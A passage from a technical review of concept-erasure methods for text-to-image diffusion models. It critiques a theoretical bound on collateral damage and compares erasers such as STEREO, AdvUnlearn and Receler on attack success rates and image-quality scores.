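In the proof, prompts in the target's region produce the target before the edit and do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. The team assumes that this probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the activation, so each of these activations must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. They also assume that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts have activations inside the overlap, and that these move just as far. Multiplying $\kappa$ by $(1-\varepsilon)/L$ gives the bound.

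To check the assumption about $L$, the team varied the prompts and measured how much the activations and the image changed. The largest ratio of image change to activation change was about 0.174. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the target's activations must then move by at least 5.5 units, and the six erasers tested on horses moved them by about 6 to 16. For dogs, the bound implies that activations for prompts about other concepts move by at least 4.9 on average.

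The second step is the weakest part of the argument. $\kappa$ measures how much of the target's region is shared, but it doesn't determine how many prompts about other concepts fall inside the shared part. Suppose the region for horses lay entirely within the region for donkeys, and 99 other concepts lay elsewhere. Then $\kappa$ would be 1, and the proof would require every prompt about another concept to land in the overlap, but at most one in a hundred could. The bound is more plausible if the average covers only close neighbours, as it did in the team's tests.

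The proof also assumes that donkey prompts in the overlap must move as far as horse prompts. An eraser might avoid this, because the denoiser receives the words of the prompt at many layers and can treat donkey and horse prompts differently even if one layer's averaged output is the same for both. Even a valid bound on movement would not prove that the model draws worse donkeys, because the assumption about $L$ implies only that small movements cause small changes in the image, not that large movements cause large ones.

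The experiments are better evidence of a trade-off than the theorem. As $\kappa$ rose from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs, the share of neighbours that STEREO preserved fell with each increase, from 32.0% to 1.8%. The average movement of neighbours' activations under STEREO, measured at another layer and on a different scale, rose from 75.9 to 257.0. Four other erasers also showed a positive correlation between movement and $\kappa$, although for SalUn it was only 0.10.

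The effect was much smaller for five further objects with overlaps between 0.37 and 0.83. Averaged over four methods, preservation fell from 65.0% for snakes to 58.8% for cars. Results varied far more between methods, with ESD preserving about 79% of neighbours across these objects and STEREO about 22%. Overlap may limit how much any method can preserve, but these methods differ mainly in how much unnecessary damage they do.

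Some methods erase certain concepts almost cleanly. AdvUnlearn removed castles from every image and preserved 83.1% of neighbours, while SEOT removed them from 98.0% of images and preserved 98.2% of neighbours. ESD removed snakes from 97.9% of images and preserved 81.3% of neighbours. No method with published results for individual concepts erased an object with $\kappa$ of 0.52 or more as cleanly.

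The estimate of $\kappa$ also depends on the sampling step and layer where the team measured it. For castles, it was 0.77 at an earlier step and between 0 and 0.39 at other layers. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of the concepts, which was more stable. They didn't test styles or nudity, and their test for leaks used indirect prompts instead of adversarial ones, so the results don't show how much a model must be damaged to resist an optimised attack.

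### Comparing components at equal damage

Zhang and colleagues applied the same loss to the text encoder and to the U-Net. At nearly equal FID, the text encoder came out 44 points ahead on nudity. R.A.C.E. and the text-encoder erasers differ by 26 to 34 points at equal CLIP scores. Damage, as measured by FID and CLIP score, explains little of the difference between a text encoder and a U-Net that both have adversarial training.

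The gap is much smaller when the comparison is with a good cross-attention eraser. Yin and colleagues report results on six concepts for Receler and AdvUnlearn, which both train against learned prompts. The attack success rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | Receler: ASR | AdvUnlearn: ASR | Receler: FID | AdvUnlearn: FID | Receler: CLIP score | AdvUnlearn: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
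| Nudity | 42.25% | 21.13% | 14.10 | 15.04 | 31.02 | 29.30 |
| Van Gogh style | 0% | 2% | 15.07 | 14.06 | 30.87 | 31.07 |
| Church | 6% | 6% | 15.65 | 14.94 | 30.74 | 30.82 |
| Parachute | 36% | 14% | 14.85 | 14.85 | 30.77 | 30.86 |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 2% | 16.37 | 14.62 | 30.42 | 30.87 |
| Tench | 6% | 8% | 14.07 | 14.21 | 30.85 | 30.96 |

On four of the six concepts, the number of successful attacks against the two erasers differs by at most one prompt out of 50. AdvUnlearn damaged the model somewhat less than Receler did on garbage trucks and Van Gogh, and about equally on churches and tench. Parachutes give the clearest evidence for erasing in the text encoder, because the attack succeeded on 18 prompts against Receler and 7 against AdvUnlearn even though their FIDs are identical and their CLIP scores nearly identical.

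On nudity, AdvUnlearn's 21-point lead came with a larger drop in CLIP score. The versions of AdvUnlearn that lost about one CLIP point instead of two had ASRs between 37% and 51%. Receler lost only 0.3 points and had an ASR of 42%. The lead may therefore disappear when the methods lower the CLIP score equally. This is a rough estimate, because other groups measured ASRs of 19% and 93% for the same attack on Receler.

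Lu and colleagues found that ESD-x and ESD-u, which both edit the denoiser, did nearly equal damage to unrelated concepts, so damage can't explain why ESD-u resisted Textual Inversion so much better. For style erasure, *VisualErase* compared sets of layers and found that those most resistant to text-free recovery also had the best FIDs, the opposite of what we would expect if robustness came from damage.

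Concept inversion also narrows the text encoder's advantage. On nudity, Yin and colleagues measured success rates of 57.75% against AdvUnlearn, 59.86% against S-GRACE and 71.13% against R.A.C.E. The gap between R.A.C.E. and the other two was therefore 11 to 13 points, compared with 26 to 34 under UnlearnDiffAtk. STEREO had the lowest rate, 5.63%, and a better CLIP score than any of the three. But it did the most harm to neighbouring concepts in Wang and colleagues' tests, so its resistance may depend on damage that the CLIP score doesn't measure.
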